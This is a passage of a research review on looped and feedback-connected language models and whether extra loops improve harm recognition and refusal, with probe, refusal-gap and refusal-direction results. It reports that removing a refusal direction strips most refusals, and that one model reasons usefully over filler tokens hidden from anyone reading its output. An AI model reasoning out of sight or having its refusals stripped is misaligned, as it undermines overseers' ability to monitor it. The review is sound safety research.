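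In some models, later loops attend more to relevant information. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models short passages that stated the answer to a question, then measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to that answer. At the first loop, the answer got no more attention in any model than it would have if attention were spread evenly. Within two more loops, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer had risen 16-fold, to about twice the even share. Huginn reached a similar level more slowly. These increases roughly match the feedback hypothesis, since the block uses earlier results to change where it attends. But attention to the answer never rose above the even share in Parcae or Rec-OLMo, and in LoopUS it fell to about 1% of that share. The measurements covered only the block's last layer.

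### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues ran controlled experiments to test whether looping helps a model store more knowledge or make better use of what it has. To measure storage, they trained small models, with 1 to 40 million parameters, on invented biographies that gave each person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the correct details to calculate how many bits of information it had memorised. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they used one loop or four. If that ratio holds for larger models, one with 1.4 billion parameters can store about 2.8 billion bits, however many times it loops.

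Looping made a large difference when models had to combine what they knew. In one task, they had to find the remainder when a nested expression such as (a × b) + c is divided by 23, without writing any intermediate steps. Each looped model in the table performs 12 layer updates, as many as the ordinary 12-layer model.

| Layers × loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
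| 2 × 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

On the longest sums, a model that applied three layers four times was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a model with twelve separate layers. Both apply twelve layers in total, so depth alone can't explain the gap. But in the image networks that Kang and colleagues trained, sharing weights gave no advantage at the same depth. The task may explain why the two results differ. A nested sum needs the same operation at every level, which a looped model can learn once but an ordinary model has to learn again in several layers. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

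This result supports repetition more than feedback. A block of two layers did slightly better than a block of three on the shorter sums, even though it has only one later layer whose results could inform an earlier one. It is also unclear whether understanding a request involves repeating one operation, as working out a nested sum does.

In another task, closer to ordinary language, models learned facts about invented people and then answered questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", but with three linked facts instead of two. Six-layer models with two or four loops needed fewer examples to learn this than six-layer models without loops. Looping should also help with the failures that Biran and colleagues found, in which a model identified John Lennon too late to look up his wife, because the layers that hold the second fact run again in the next loop.

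Zhu and colleagues also proved that a simplified one-layer looped model can follow a chain of D linked facts in a number of loops that grows with log₂ D. Each loop joins shorter chains into longer ones, which doubles the length the model can cover. The proof assumes that tokens can attend in both directions, but tokens in Ouro cannot.

A model that can chain facts across loops may not learn to do so from ordinary text. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, added a re-read loop to Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained the model to complete one step of a task per loop, with a target for each intermediate step. The model kept this behaviour when later training graded only its final answers. It still reached 70% accuracy at a depth of 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth covered by its step-by-step training. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence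 that Huginn, which had no such training, solves arithmetic problems step by step across its loops.

Ouro may also have trouble passing information from one loop to the next in a form that it can report. In *Loop as a Bridge* (2026), Chen, Liu and Shao added the pattern for a concept to Ouro's hidden states during a chosen loop, then asked the model to identify the concept. It succeeded mainly when they had added the pattern in the final loop. The model might still have used patterns added in earlier loops in ways it couldn't put into words, but the extra loops did not make them easier to report.

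These experiments suggest that loops might help a model make safety judgments when it has to infer the harm by combining parts of a request. Suppose someone mentions that a former partner has cut off contact, then asks how to find a person's new address and what time a certain office closes. Each part is fairly ordinary, and the danger appears only when the model connects them. More processing could help the model recognize the harm because the text contains all the necessary information.

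Loops should not help when the model lacks the fact that makes a request dangerous. If someone asks for the best way to combine two cleaning products, and the model never learned that they react to form a poisonous gas, looping over the question can't supply that fact. A larger model might know it, or the operator could include it in the prompt. When Geiping and colleagues put a relevant fact before each question in a science quiz, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. They suggest that looped models are better at reasoning about information they are given than at memorising it. But Pythia-12B, an ordinary model, gained slightly more from the same facts, so supplying the missing fact is useful with or without loops.

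## Connections from later layers back to earlier ones

A feedback connection sends information directly from a particular later layer to a particular earlier one, whereas a looped model gets information from its last layer to its first by running the whole block again. Feedback connections are closer to the brain's top-down projections, such as those from IT to V4. Researchers have added them to language models during and after training, and have tested them mostly on arithmetic, logic and general knowledge.

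### The same token or the next one

Suppose layer 20's output for a token goes back to layer 5 for the same token. Layer 5 would then need a result that depends on its own output. Tang and Lu (2026) point out in *Turbo Connection* that the model can only resolve this circular dependency by running its layers again. Same-token feedback therefore takes at least two passes, one to compute layer 20's output and another in which layer 5 uses it.

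Sending the feedback to the next token avoids the problem. When generating text, a model finishes all its layers for one token before starting the next, so layer 20's output for the first token is ready when layer 5 begins on the second. This adds very little computation, but it doesn't change the first token's hidden state, so it can only help with later tokens.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, compared next-token and same-token feedback using ReFlux, which keeps an existing model's weights fixed and trains only a small router to choose the feedback connections for each stretch of text and set their strength. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 67.9% without feedback, 69.8% with next-token feedback and 70.0% with same-token feedback. On these tasks, the extra 0.2 points did not justify the second pass that same-token feedback requires, which nearly doubled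 the running time in the two smaller models they timed. Next-token feedback added 2% to 8%.

The largest gains came on two benchmarks that require combining facts from different passages. With same-token feedback, Qwen3-8B's scores on these rose from 57.2% to 61.7% and from 44.5% to 49.5%. Its score on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word or gap in a sentence refers to, rose by only 0.5 points. Interpreting a misleading request can take both skills, so it's unclear which result better predicts how much feedback would help with such requests.

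Ye and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback matters. Keeping the layers and feedback strength fixed, they sent back the later layer's hidden state, the earlier layer's own state, or the difference between the two. Gemma3-4B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 23.7 without feedback, 23.9 with the earlier layer's own state, 22.8 with the later state and 21.9 with the difference. All three versions involved the same amount of processing, so extra depth cannot explain why the two that used the later state helped and the other did not. This is some of the best evidence that feedback offers more than repeated processing, although it concerns predicting ordinary text rather than making safety judgments.

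### Early designs

The Feedback Transformer (Fan and colleagues, 2020) merges the outputs of all layers for each token into one memory that every layer can read when processing later tokens. Even the lowest layer can then use the top layer's output for all earlier tokens. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note a drawback: training has to process the text one token at a time. Ordinary transformers are practical to train in large part because they process all the tokens of a training text at once.

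Hwang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used feedback in *TransformerFAM* to give models a working memory for long texts. They divided the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and gave each layer 64 memory slots, which summarise what the layer has processed so far. The layer then reads its own slots when it processes the next block. This improved results on long texts in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. But because each layer receives feedback only from itself, the design resembles lateral recurrence and does not give early layers the results of later ones.

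### Turbo Connection

Tang and Lu added between 15 and 45 next-token connections to existing models. If a connection runs from layer s to an earlier layer ℓ, the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ becomes

h(i, ℓ) = [usual output of layer ℓ] + α D h(i − g, s),

where D is a learned matrix, α sets the strength of the connection and g is how many tokens back the feedback comes from. D starts at zero, so before training the altered model behaves exactly like the original. With g = 1, training has to proceed token by token. With g = 4, the model can process four tokens at once, but each result takes four tokens to arrive.

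The longest path through such a model grows with the length of the text. A 16-layer model that reads a 24-token request with g = 4 has a path of up to 16 × 24 ÷ 4 = 96 layers, as many as Ouro-1.4B applies in four loops. But the path runs across tokens, and each token still gets only 16 layer updates.

The table gives accuracy after training on the same data without and with the connections, using g = 4. Parity means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. The models had to answer the word problems without writing out any working.

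| Model | Parity | Multi-step arithmetic | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92.9% → 100% | 38.2% → 42.7% | 7.2% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 100% | 48.3% → 51.9% | 23.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 53.8% → 100% | 36.1% → 45.8% | 15.9% → 20.3% |

Parity suits this design very well, because a model only has to pass one running result from digit to digit. An 8B model trained on strings of up to 10 digits was still perfectly accurate on strings of up to 30. Gains were smaller on the word problems, the task closest to an ordinary request. Each training step with g = 4 took four to five times as long as usual. With g = 8 or more and strong connections, the 1B model did no better than guessing on parity, so badly chosen feedback settings can make a working model fail.

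Tang and Lu also tried feeding only the model's next-token prediction back into its input. This raised the 1B model's parity score to 96.5% but did not help with arithmetic or word problems.

### Feedback with a teacher

Tirosh and colleagues had more success feeding back predictions, by training models to use them from the start. In their design, LIFT, the model receives each token along with its own earlier prediction for that token, given as the 1,024 most likely options and their probabilities. For example, after "How do I kill a", the input for the next word could include the probabilities the model had assigned to "process" and "person".

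Normally the model would have to produce each of these predictions before it could train on the next token. LIFT avoids this wait by having a second model, the teacher, process the training text in advance and supply all the predictions. The new model learns to predict the next token and to match the teacher's probabilities. For the last tenth of training, it switches to its own predictions, which it must rely on once training ends.

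Tirosh and colleagues first tested two-layer models on a task that requires keeping track of five reordered items. An ordinary transformer with eight times the training solved sequences of up to 6 steps but was at chance from 12 steps on. LIFT solved 12-step sequences perfectly, even with that transformer as its teacher. With a recurrent teacher, LIFT was right 96% of the time at 32 steps, twice the length of the longest sequence in its training.

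In general language models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters, LIFT beat ordinary transformers trained on the same amount of text, and matched or beat those given the same amount of computation. The largest gains were on procedural tasks such as arithmetic and continuing patterns.

A prediction of the next word may contain little information about whether a request is harmful. LIFT might therefore pass on less of the information that probes can find in the middle layers than designs that send hidden states do.

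### Which layers are worth feeding back

Attention Latent Feedback, the design that Xiong and colleagues introduced, lets the model choose. Each attention or feedforward step combines its usual input x with the previous token's outputs v(i) from the same depth and above:

input = (1 − ρ) x + ρ Σ β(i) M(i) v(i).

Here ρ is the share of feedback, which starts at 1%. The weights β(i) depend on the content of the outputs, and each M(i) is a learned adjustment. A further scaling factor keeps the two parts comparable in size. The model also adds the top layer's final state to the next token's input.

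Xiong and colleagues trained models normally for three quarters of the training steps and then switched the feedback on. In the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. Scores rose by 3.1 points in maths and 2.6 in reading comprehension but only 0.8 in knowledge, which fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that looping does not help a model store facts. The feedback adds about 1% to the computation per generated token and about 25% to the computation for training. Xiong and colleagues say that using that extra training computation on a larger ordinary model would be about equally efficient.

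When the researchers fed back the output of only one block of layers, the seventh of eight worked best in one model and the eighth of ten in another. In the full design, most of the weight went to outputs from the same depth or slightly above. Models that used a plain average of the four nearest outputs kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in prediction, although they still received the top layer's state at their input. Much of the useful feedback was therefore short-range, like the exchanges between neighbouring visual areas.

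In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base a second hidden state, which passes from each token to the next, and let every step in the model's 32 layers learn how much to read from it and write to it. Here too, the middle layers read and wrote the most, and the top third wrote almost nothing. In a safety setting, feedback from the middle layers might mainly carry information about whether a request is harmful, since the push towards refusal comes mostly from the last quarter of the layers.

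On three sets of competition maths problems, this model scored 5 to 13 points higher than an ordinary model trained on the same data. When the two were trained with equal computation, it was still ahead on those problems but level on broader tests. Cai and colleagues also trained a version with meaningless filler tokens in place of part of its written reasoning. It got 21% of grade-school maths problems right when it had to answer at once and 40% after about a thousand filler tokens. The gain disappeared when they set the second state to zero at those tokens. A model like this can do useful reasoning that nobody reading its output would see, which is a drawback for safety even if feedback improves its judgments.

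### Feedback while reading the prompt

Most of these results concern text that a model writes, but a safety judgment depends on the prompt. Next-token feedback can work on the prompt too. At the template tokens that follow a request, feedback would give the early layers what the later layers computed about the whole request. The model could use this information before it generates the first word of its reply.

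Developers may leave feedback off while the model reads the prompt, because processing all the prompt's tokens at once is fastest. LIFT trains the model to read prompts in one pass without feedback. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of this on their 4-billion-parameter model. On 13 tests in which the models wrote their own answers, the ordinary model scored 37.5%. The feedback model scored 38.0% after reading the prompt in one pass without feedback, and 39.7% after reading it twice, with feedback the second time. About three quarters of the gain depended on using feedback to read the prompt. With the single pass, feedback could not affect the first word of the reply, so any safety test has to specify how the model reads its prompts.

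### Back-patching

The most direct test of whether a model retrieves information too late to use it is an experiment by Biran and colleagues, who moved results from later layers to earlier ones. They studied phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" that a model completed incorrectly although it could recall both facts needed. They excluded questions that the model could answer with part of the wording missing, since those answers might have come from associations. This left between 202 and 595 failures for each of six models.

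To find out when a model had identified Lennon, the researchers copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into a different prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. If the description named Lennon, they counted him as identified. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of identification first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. It also came later in failures for three other models, but slightly earlier for the remaining two. Timing alone therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that models fail because the first step finishes too late.

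To test the idea with back-patching, the researchers ran each question twice. On the second run, they replaced one token's hidden state at an earlier layer with that token's later-layer state from the first run. They did this at "Imagine" and, separately, at the last token of the question. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers corrected the answer. The 66% was for Pythia 6.9B, and the figures for Llama 3 8B were 39% and 47%.

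These are all best-case results, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers to try. If each pair had an independent 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a random disturbance would rarely produce "Yoko Ono", so luck is unlikely to explain most of the corrections. The successes also followed a pattern. At the last token, copying from upper layers to lower ones worked best, as expected from the theory. But at "Imagine", the best states to copy came from fairly low layers, so those corrections may be due more to extra processing than to conclusions reached in later layers.

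### What is known about safety

None of these papers tests whether feedback connections improve harm recognition or refusal. The gains on questions that combine several facts are encouraging, but those tasks only require the model to find the right answer.

*Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution, though its experiments used small recurrent models that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles, not language models. At each step, the method pushes apart the hidden states of cells that have different tentative answers. This clearly improved accuracy in four of six combinations of model and puzzle. On Sudoku, however, a constant push that ignored the tentative answers worked just as well, so the content of the feedback made no difference there.

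Feedback did not improve one model's performance on mazes, where 71 of its 72 wrong answers were already confident. Kamiya and colleagues explain that feedback based on a model's current predictions strengthens whatever those predictions imply, right or wrong. The research on illusions and hysteresis raised the same concern, that feedback could reinforce a model's misreading of a request.

### A safety version of back-patching

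The danger of a request can depend on an indirect reference: "My flatmate is allergic to peanuts. Which sauce would best hide the taste of the food she avoids?" The model has to work out that the food is peanuts, then connect this with the allergy and the wish to hide the taste. If it identifies the food only in a late layer, too few layers may be left for it to recognise the danger, and it may treat the request as an ordinary cooking question.

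The harmless version of the request changes only the first sentence, to "My flatmate can't stand coriander." The question is identical, so the model can tell the two requests apart only by connecting the question with the first sentence.

As in the original experiment, researchers would first need to find cases where the model identifies the food correctly when asked and refuses a direct request to hide peanuts from someone with the allergy, but helps with the indirect version. They would then copy the late hidden state at "avoids" into an earlier layer and let the model continue. If late identification caused the failure, a probe at the end of the request should now give the peanut version a higher harm score, and the model should refuse it more often. The harm score and refusal rate should not change much for the coriander version.

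The test would need three safeguards that the original lacked. Researchers should choose the pair of layers using half of the requests and report results only for the other half, because the best of hundreds of attempts can look good by chance. They should also avoid copying from the template tokens, where the late state may already contain a push to refuse. Copying that push would increase refusals without improving the model's understanding. Finally, they should judge the result by the refusal gap, so that a general rise in refusals does not count as an improvement.

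Two control copies would show whether late information is what improves recognition. One would feed back the earlier layer's own state, as Ye and colleagues did. The other would insert the late state from the coriander request into the peanut request. All three copies would use the same layers and strength, so they would add the same amount of processing. If late information is what helps, only the copy that feeds back the peanut request's own late state should improve recognition.

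A positive result would justify testing permanent connections in a chat model, with feedback switched on while the model reads the prompt. ReFlux would suit this test because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so researchers could run the same safety-trained model with and without feedback. Switching feedback off in a model trained to depend on it would make the comparison unfair. When Cai and colleagues removed the second state from their model, its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70% to zero.

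## Whether extra loops improve recognition or refusal

Two groups of researchers have tested how loop count affects safety in the Ouro models. Zhu and colleagues, who built the models, think extra loops help Ouro tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro can mostly do this after one loop, and that later loops mainly make it refuse the requests it recognizes as harmful. The measurements fit Azizi and colleagues' explanation better, but neither group tested recognition separately on ambiguous requests.

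### Ouro's safety test

Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, using every loop count from 1 to 8. GPT-4o scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. In both the 1.4B and 2.6B models, replies became less harmful as the loop count rose. With four loops, 0.9% of replies from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (about three) and 0.3% of those from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (about one) got the worst score. The rate was also 0.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a larger model without loops, so loops aren't necessary to reach this level.

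Harmfulness kept falling as loops increased from five to eight, beyond the four used for most of Ouro's training, while scores on other tests declined. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated refinement keeps improving safety even when the model's knowledge starts to decline. Lost ability probably doesn't explain the drop in harmfulness in the base models, because their MMLU scores at eight loops were only two to three points below their peak. But the models may simply have refused more of everything, which HEx-PHI doesn't measure. The test also cut off the base models' replies after 128 tokens, so it would have missed any harmful details that came later.

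To see why extra loops helped, Zhu and colleagues compared 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all began with "How to". They took Ouro-1.4B's hidden state at the last token of each question and plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The harmful and harmless questions moved further apart as the number of loops increased. Most of the questions that received unsafe answers were near the boundary between the two groups. The researchers suggest that the model gives unsafe answers when it has trouble distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones, and that more loops help it tell them apart.

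That reading supports the feedback hypothesis, but the plot could have another explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token before the reply depend more on whether the model is about to refuse than on whether the request is harmful. A harmful question that the model is about to answer would therefore lie closer to the harmless questions, even if the model had recognised the harm. Its position near the boundary could reflect that the model is about to answer and show little about why.

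### Measuring refusal when the text gets worse

Azizi and colleagues included harmless requests, so they could measure the refusal gap. Their 260 harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, the unsafe part of XSTest and AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. Half of their 200 harmless prompts were JailbreakBench's topic-matched counterparts to its harmful ones, and the other half were safe XSTest questions. A guard model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

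With too few loops, Ouro often repeats itself or produces nonsense. A judge may count rambling about a harmful topic as harmful help, even if nobody could use it. The researchers therefore discarded any reply if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences had already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its adjacent word pairs were the same word repeated. With four loops, at least 92% of replies passed this filter. With one loop, 96% of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's replies to harmful prompts passed, but only 58% of Ouro-1.4B's and 38% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's did. The remaining replies may not be typical, so the two 1.4B models' results are more trustworthy from two loops upwards.

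The effect was also measured in three ways to check that it did not depend on the method: on ordinary replies, on replies after capping the model's written reasoning, and on replies cut to the same length at every loop count. Before filtering, the three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other at two or more loops.

A fourth method, which needed no generated text, compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a sentence agreeing to help and a sentence refusing. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the agreeing sentence the higher probability for 77.0% of harmful prompts with one loop and 40.5% with four. The figure barely changed on harmless prompts. But the other two models give this result little support. Ouro-1.4B gave the agreeing sentence the higher probability for 87.0% of harmful prompts with one loop and 89.5% with four, although the average margin in favor of agreeing was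 smaller with four. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect.

### Refusal keeps improving after recognition levels off

For each loop count, Azizi and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token, using 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. They tested each probe on prompts it had not been trained on. The table combines the probe results with the models' behaviour.

| Model | Loops | Probe AUC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
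|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.960 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 0.981 | 71.6% | 15.1% | 0.565 | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 3 | 0.983 | 84.6% | 12.0% | 0.726 | 11.7% | 71.7% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.982 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 0.737 | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.967 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 0.987 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
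| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 3 | 0.988 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 0.785 | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.986 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.982 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 0.463 | 34.4% | 51.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 0.988 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 0.801 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 3 | 0.988 | 88.1% | 6.5% | 0.815 | 3.8% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.989 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 0.834 | 3.5% | 80.0% |

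Between two and four loops, the probe's AUC hardly changed in any model, but the refusal gap rose from 0.565 to 0.737 in Ouro-1.4B and from 0.644 to 0.827 in its Thinking version. The third and fourth loops therefore improved refusal without measurably improving recognition. This is the best evidence for Azizi and colleagues' account, because it doesn't rely on the garbled replies that the smaller models produce with one loop.

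An operator who halved the loop count of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking to save money would keep 89% of its maths accuracy, but harmful compliance would rise more than fivefold. An operator who tested only maths might not notice. Halving the loops of the larger Thinking model had a much smaller effect, raising harmful compliance from 3.5% to 5.4%.

Azizi and colleagues say that refusal disappears faster than the ability to do maths. At one loop, each model had lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy, but the difference was statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

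The number of layer updates doesn't fully explain when refusal appears. One loop of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking passes through 48 layers, as many as two loops of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Yet after those 48 layers, the larger model had a refusal gap of 0.463, compared with 0.644 for the smaller one. The share of its usual computation that a model has completed also seems to matter.

Ouro's training may explain this. The exit gate, which learns when the model should stop looping, also sets how much each loop's prediction counts in training. Zhu and colleagues measured the gate's average weights on exam questions in one set of test models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and a limit of four loops. The weights were 0.04% for the first loop, 9% for the second, 38% for the third and 53% for the fourth. If they were similar while Ouro was training, then training did little to make the first loop produce a good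 reply, and stopping there interrupts a computation spread over several loops.

These experiments therefore show only what the later loops do in a model trained to use them, not that adding loops to an ordinary model would make it safer. An ordinary 24-layer model trained to answer after its last layer might refuse much better than Ouro-1.4B does after one loop of 24 layers.

The loss of refusal also appears in Huginn, a re-read loop. As released, Huginn helped with 45.5% of harmful requests even with 32 loops, and only a third of its replies passed the text filter, so it had little safety behaviour to lose. After Azizi and colleagues gave it standard safety training, it helped with 19.4% of harmful requests with four loops, 4.0% with eight and 3.1% with 32. Most of the improvement came by the eighth loop, about where Huginn's reading accuracy also levels off. The study gives no probe results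 for Huginn, so it is unclear whether recognition and refusal separate there too.

### A refusal direction that has not settled

Azizi and colleagues studied the refusal direction to find out why a model that can recognise harm after one loop might not refuse. They calculated this direction after each loop from the prompts the model refused and those it answered. They then compared it with the direction after the fourth loop using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After one loop, the cosine was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in its Thinking version and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. After two loops, it was 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97, respectively.

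The direction matters because Ouro uses the same final component to turn hidden states into words, however many loops it runs. That component can respond strongly to a signal in one direction and hardly at all to the same signal in another, whereas a probe trained separately for each loop can find the signal in whichever direction it lies. After one loop, some but not all of the information already lay along the four-loop direction. Scoring Ouro-1.4B's one-loop states using only that direction gave an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on those states.

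The researchers tested whether the refusal direction affects behaviour by removing it from the models' hidden states. Removing it after four loops cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%, and its refusal gap from 0.80 to 0.08. The Thinking models depended on it much less. Their refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 75% in the smaller model and from 95% to 89% in the larger one, so they must have other ways to refuse.

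The researchers also added the four-loop direction to hidden states after one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. The refusal gap rose from −0.17 to 0.22, whereas a random change of the same size raised it only to −0.05. In the other two models, adding the direction increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, so the gap hardly improved.

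An unsettled direction is therefore only part of the explanation. If a settled direction were all that was missing after one loop, supplying it should have brought the refusal gap close to its four-loop value in all three models. Even in the most successful case, the gap remained far below the 0.827 that Ouro-1.4B-Thinking reaches with four loops. Later loops must also do something else, such as linking refusal to the requests that should be refused.

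Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, suggest that this process does not require loops. Halfway through its layers, a probe for harm already had an AUC of 0.975, but c was only 0.12, and three quarters of the way through it was still only 0.53. As in Ouro, harm was readable long before the refusal direction reached its final form. Ouro's later loops may be doing what the later layers do in an ordinary model, as the rival explanation based on depth predicts.

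### Removing layers from ordinary models

Azizi and colleagues argue that looped models lose refusal before other abilities, while ordinary models lose it last. In addition to the Qwen3-1.7B test described earlier, they removed one of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model kept 51% of its maths accuracy and 81% of its refusal gap.

We can learn much only from the smallest cuts, because removing more layers soon ruins the text. With two layers removed, only 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies to harmful requests passed the filter. With half its layers removed, the model solved fewer than 1% of the maths problems, yet the researchers scored 94% of its replies to harmful requests and 98% of its replies to harmless ones as refusals. A model in that state is not making safety judgments, so its apparent refusals don't show whether it can still recognise harm.

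Using maths as the comparison may also favour the ordinary models. One wrong token can spoil a long calculation, whereas a refusal needs only a short, familiar phrase. Slight damage would then reduce maths accuracy before it reduced refusals, even if it affected every part of the model equally. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusals declined faster than its maths accuracy even though refusals should be harder to damage, which makes its result more striking. The control rules out the idea that any cut in computation damages refusal first, but it doesn't show that the loops themselves cause the difference, because only Ouro had any training in answering before its full depth.

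### Reconciling the plot and the probe

The PCA results from Zhu and colleagues and the probe results from Azizi and colleagues can both be right, because a PCA plot shows only the largest differences between questions, while a probe can use a small one.

Suppose the questions differ by about 10 units in two directions that reflect topic and length, and by 1 unit in a third direction that reflects harm. A two-dimensional PCA plot would mostly show topic and length, with harmful and harmless questions mixed together. A probe could still separate them using the third direction. If later loops increased the harm difference to 15 units, the groups would move apart on the plot even though the probe's accuracy had little room to improve.

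The growing separation on the plot may still help explain why refusals improve, because the rest of the model may respond to a large difference but not to a small one. If so, later loops make existing information easier to use by amplifying it, rather than recognising harm that earlier loops had missed.

Extra loops may also have improved recognition more than the probe's AUC scores suggest. Ouro-1.4B's AUC rose from 0.960 after one loop to 0.982 after four, so the share of pairs the probe put in the wrong order fell by more than half, from 4.0% to 1.8%. Nearly all of that improvement came with the second loop. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because AUC varied by about 0.01 between the five parts into which the researchers divided the prompts.

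A small average gain could hide a large one on difficult requests. If 10% of the harmless requests had misleading wording and the probe made mistakes only on pairs containing one of them, an overall AUC of 0.960 would mean an AUC of 0.60 on the misleading requests (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.960). An overall AUC of 0.982 would mean 0.82 on those requests. The second loop would then have improved recognition from little better than guessing to fairly good on the requests where the feedback hypothesis predicts a benefit. The same overall figures could also come from a slight improvement on every kind of request, and the published averages don't show which happened.

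A high AUC can also overstate how well the model recognises harm, because probes partly learn the phrasing typical of their test sets. Azizi and colleagues tested their probes on new prompts but not on new sources. If familiar phrasing explains some of the success after one loop, the AUC at that point would be lower on a harder test, and later loops might improve it more.

Guard models test recognition more directly because they only label text, so a weak link between recognition and refusal cannot affect the result. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested CoLaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that updates a hidden state over six steps before giving its label. CoLaGuard is not a looped transformer, but as in the Ouro experiments, the researchers stopped the same trained model after fewer steps. Its F1 score, averaged over the labels, rose with each increase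 in the number of steps they tried, from 80.9 with no steps to 83.8 with all six.

Extra processing can therefore improve harm classification, at least in a model trained to use it. But even with no hidden steps, CoLaGuard scored 5.4 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model that doesn't reason before labelling. Training on examples with reasoning seems to have contributed more than the hidden steps did. CoLaGuard was also trained with six steps, so testing it without them may exaggerate their value, as stopping Ouro early may.

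### False refusals as the loop count rises

If extra loops correct misreadings of alarming words, models should refuse fewer harmless requests as the loop count rises. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B refused 40.0% of harmless prompts with one loop and 15.0% with four. It refused fewer harmless prompts while refusing more of the harmful ones, so the change was not a general increase in caution. Most of the fall came with the second loop, as did most of the gain in probe AUC. From the third loop to the fourth, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts both rose by three or four percentage points, so the gap between them barely changed.

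Only the XSTest half of these prompts is mainly misleadingly worded questions, and the study doesn't give refusal rates for each half. The one-loop figure also excludes many garbled replies, so it's hard to tell whether the model had misread the questions or was struggling to write any sensible answer.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, reported false refusals separately for XSTest's 250 safe questions and for 1,319 hard OR-Bench prompts. They also measured how often the models gave harmful help in response to plain harmful requests, averaged over four test sets. The table shows the results for the base Ouro models as released.

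| Model | Loops | Safe XSTest questions refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 25.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 39.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 3 | 9.2% | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 1 | 12.0% | 3.6% | 41.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2 | 10.0% | 8.6% | 21.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 3 | 11.6% | 9.9% | 29.6% |
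| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 11.2% | 11.0% | 28.3% |

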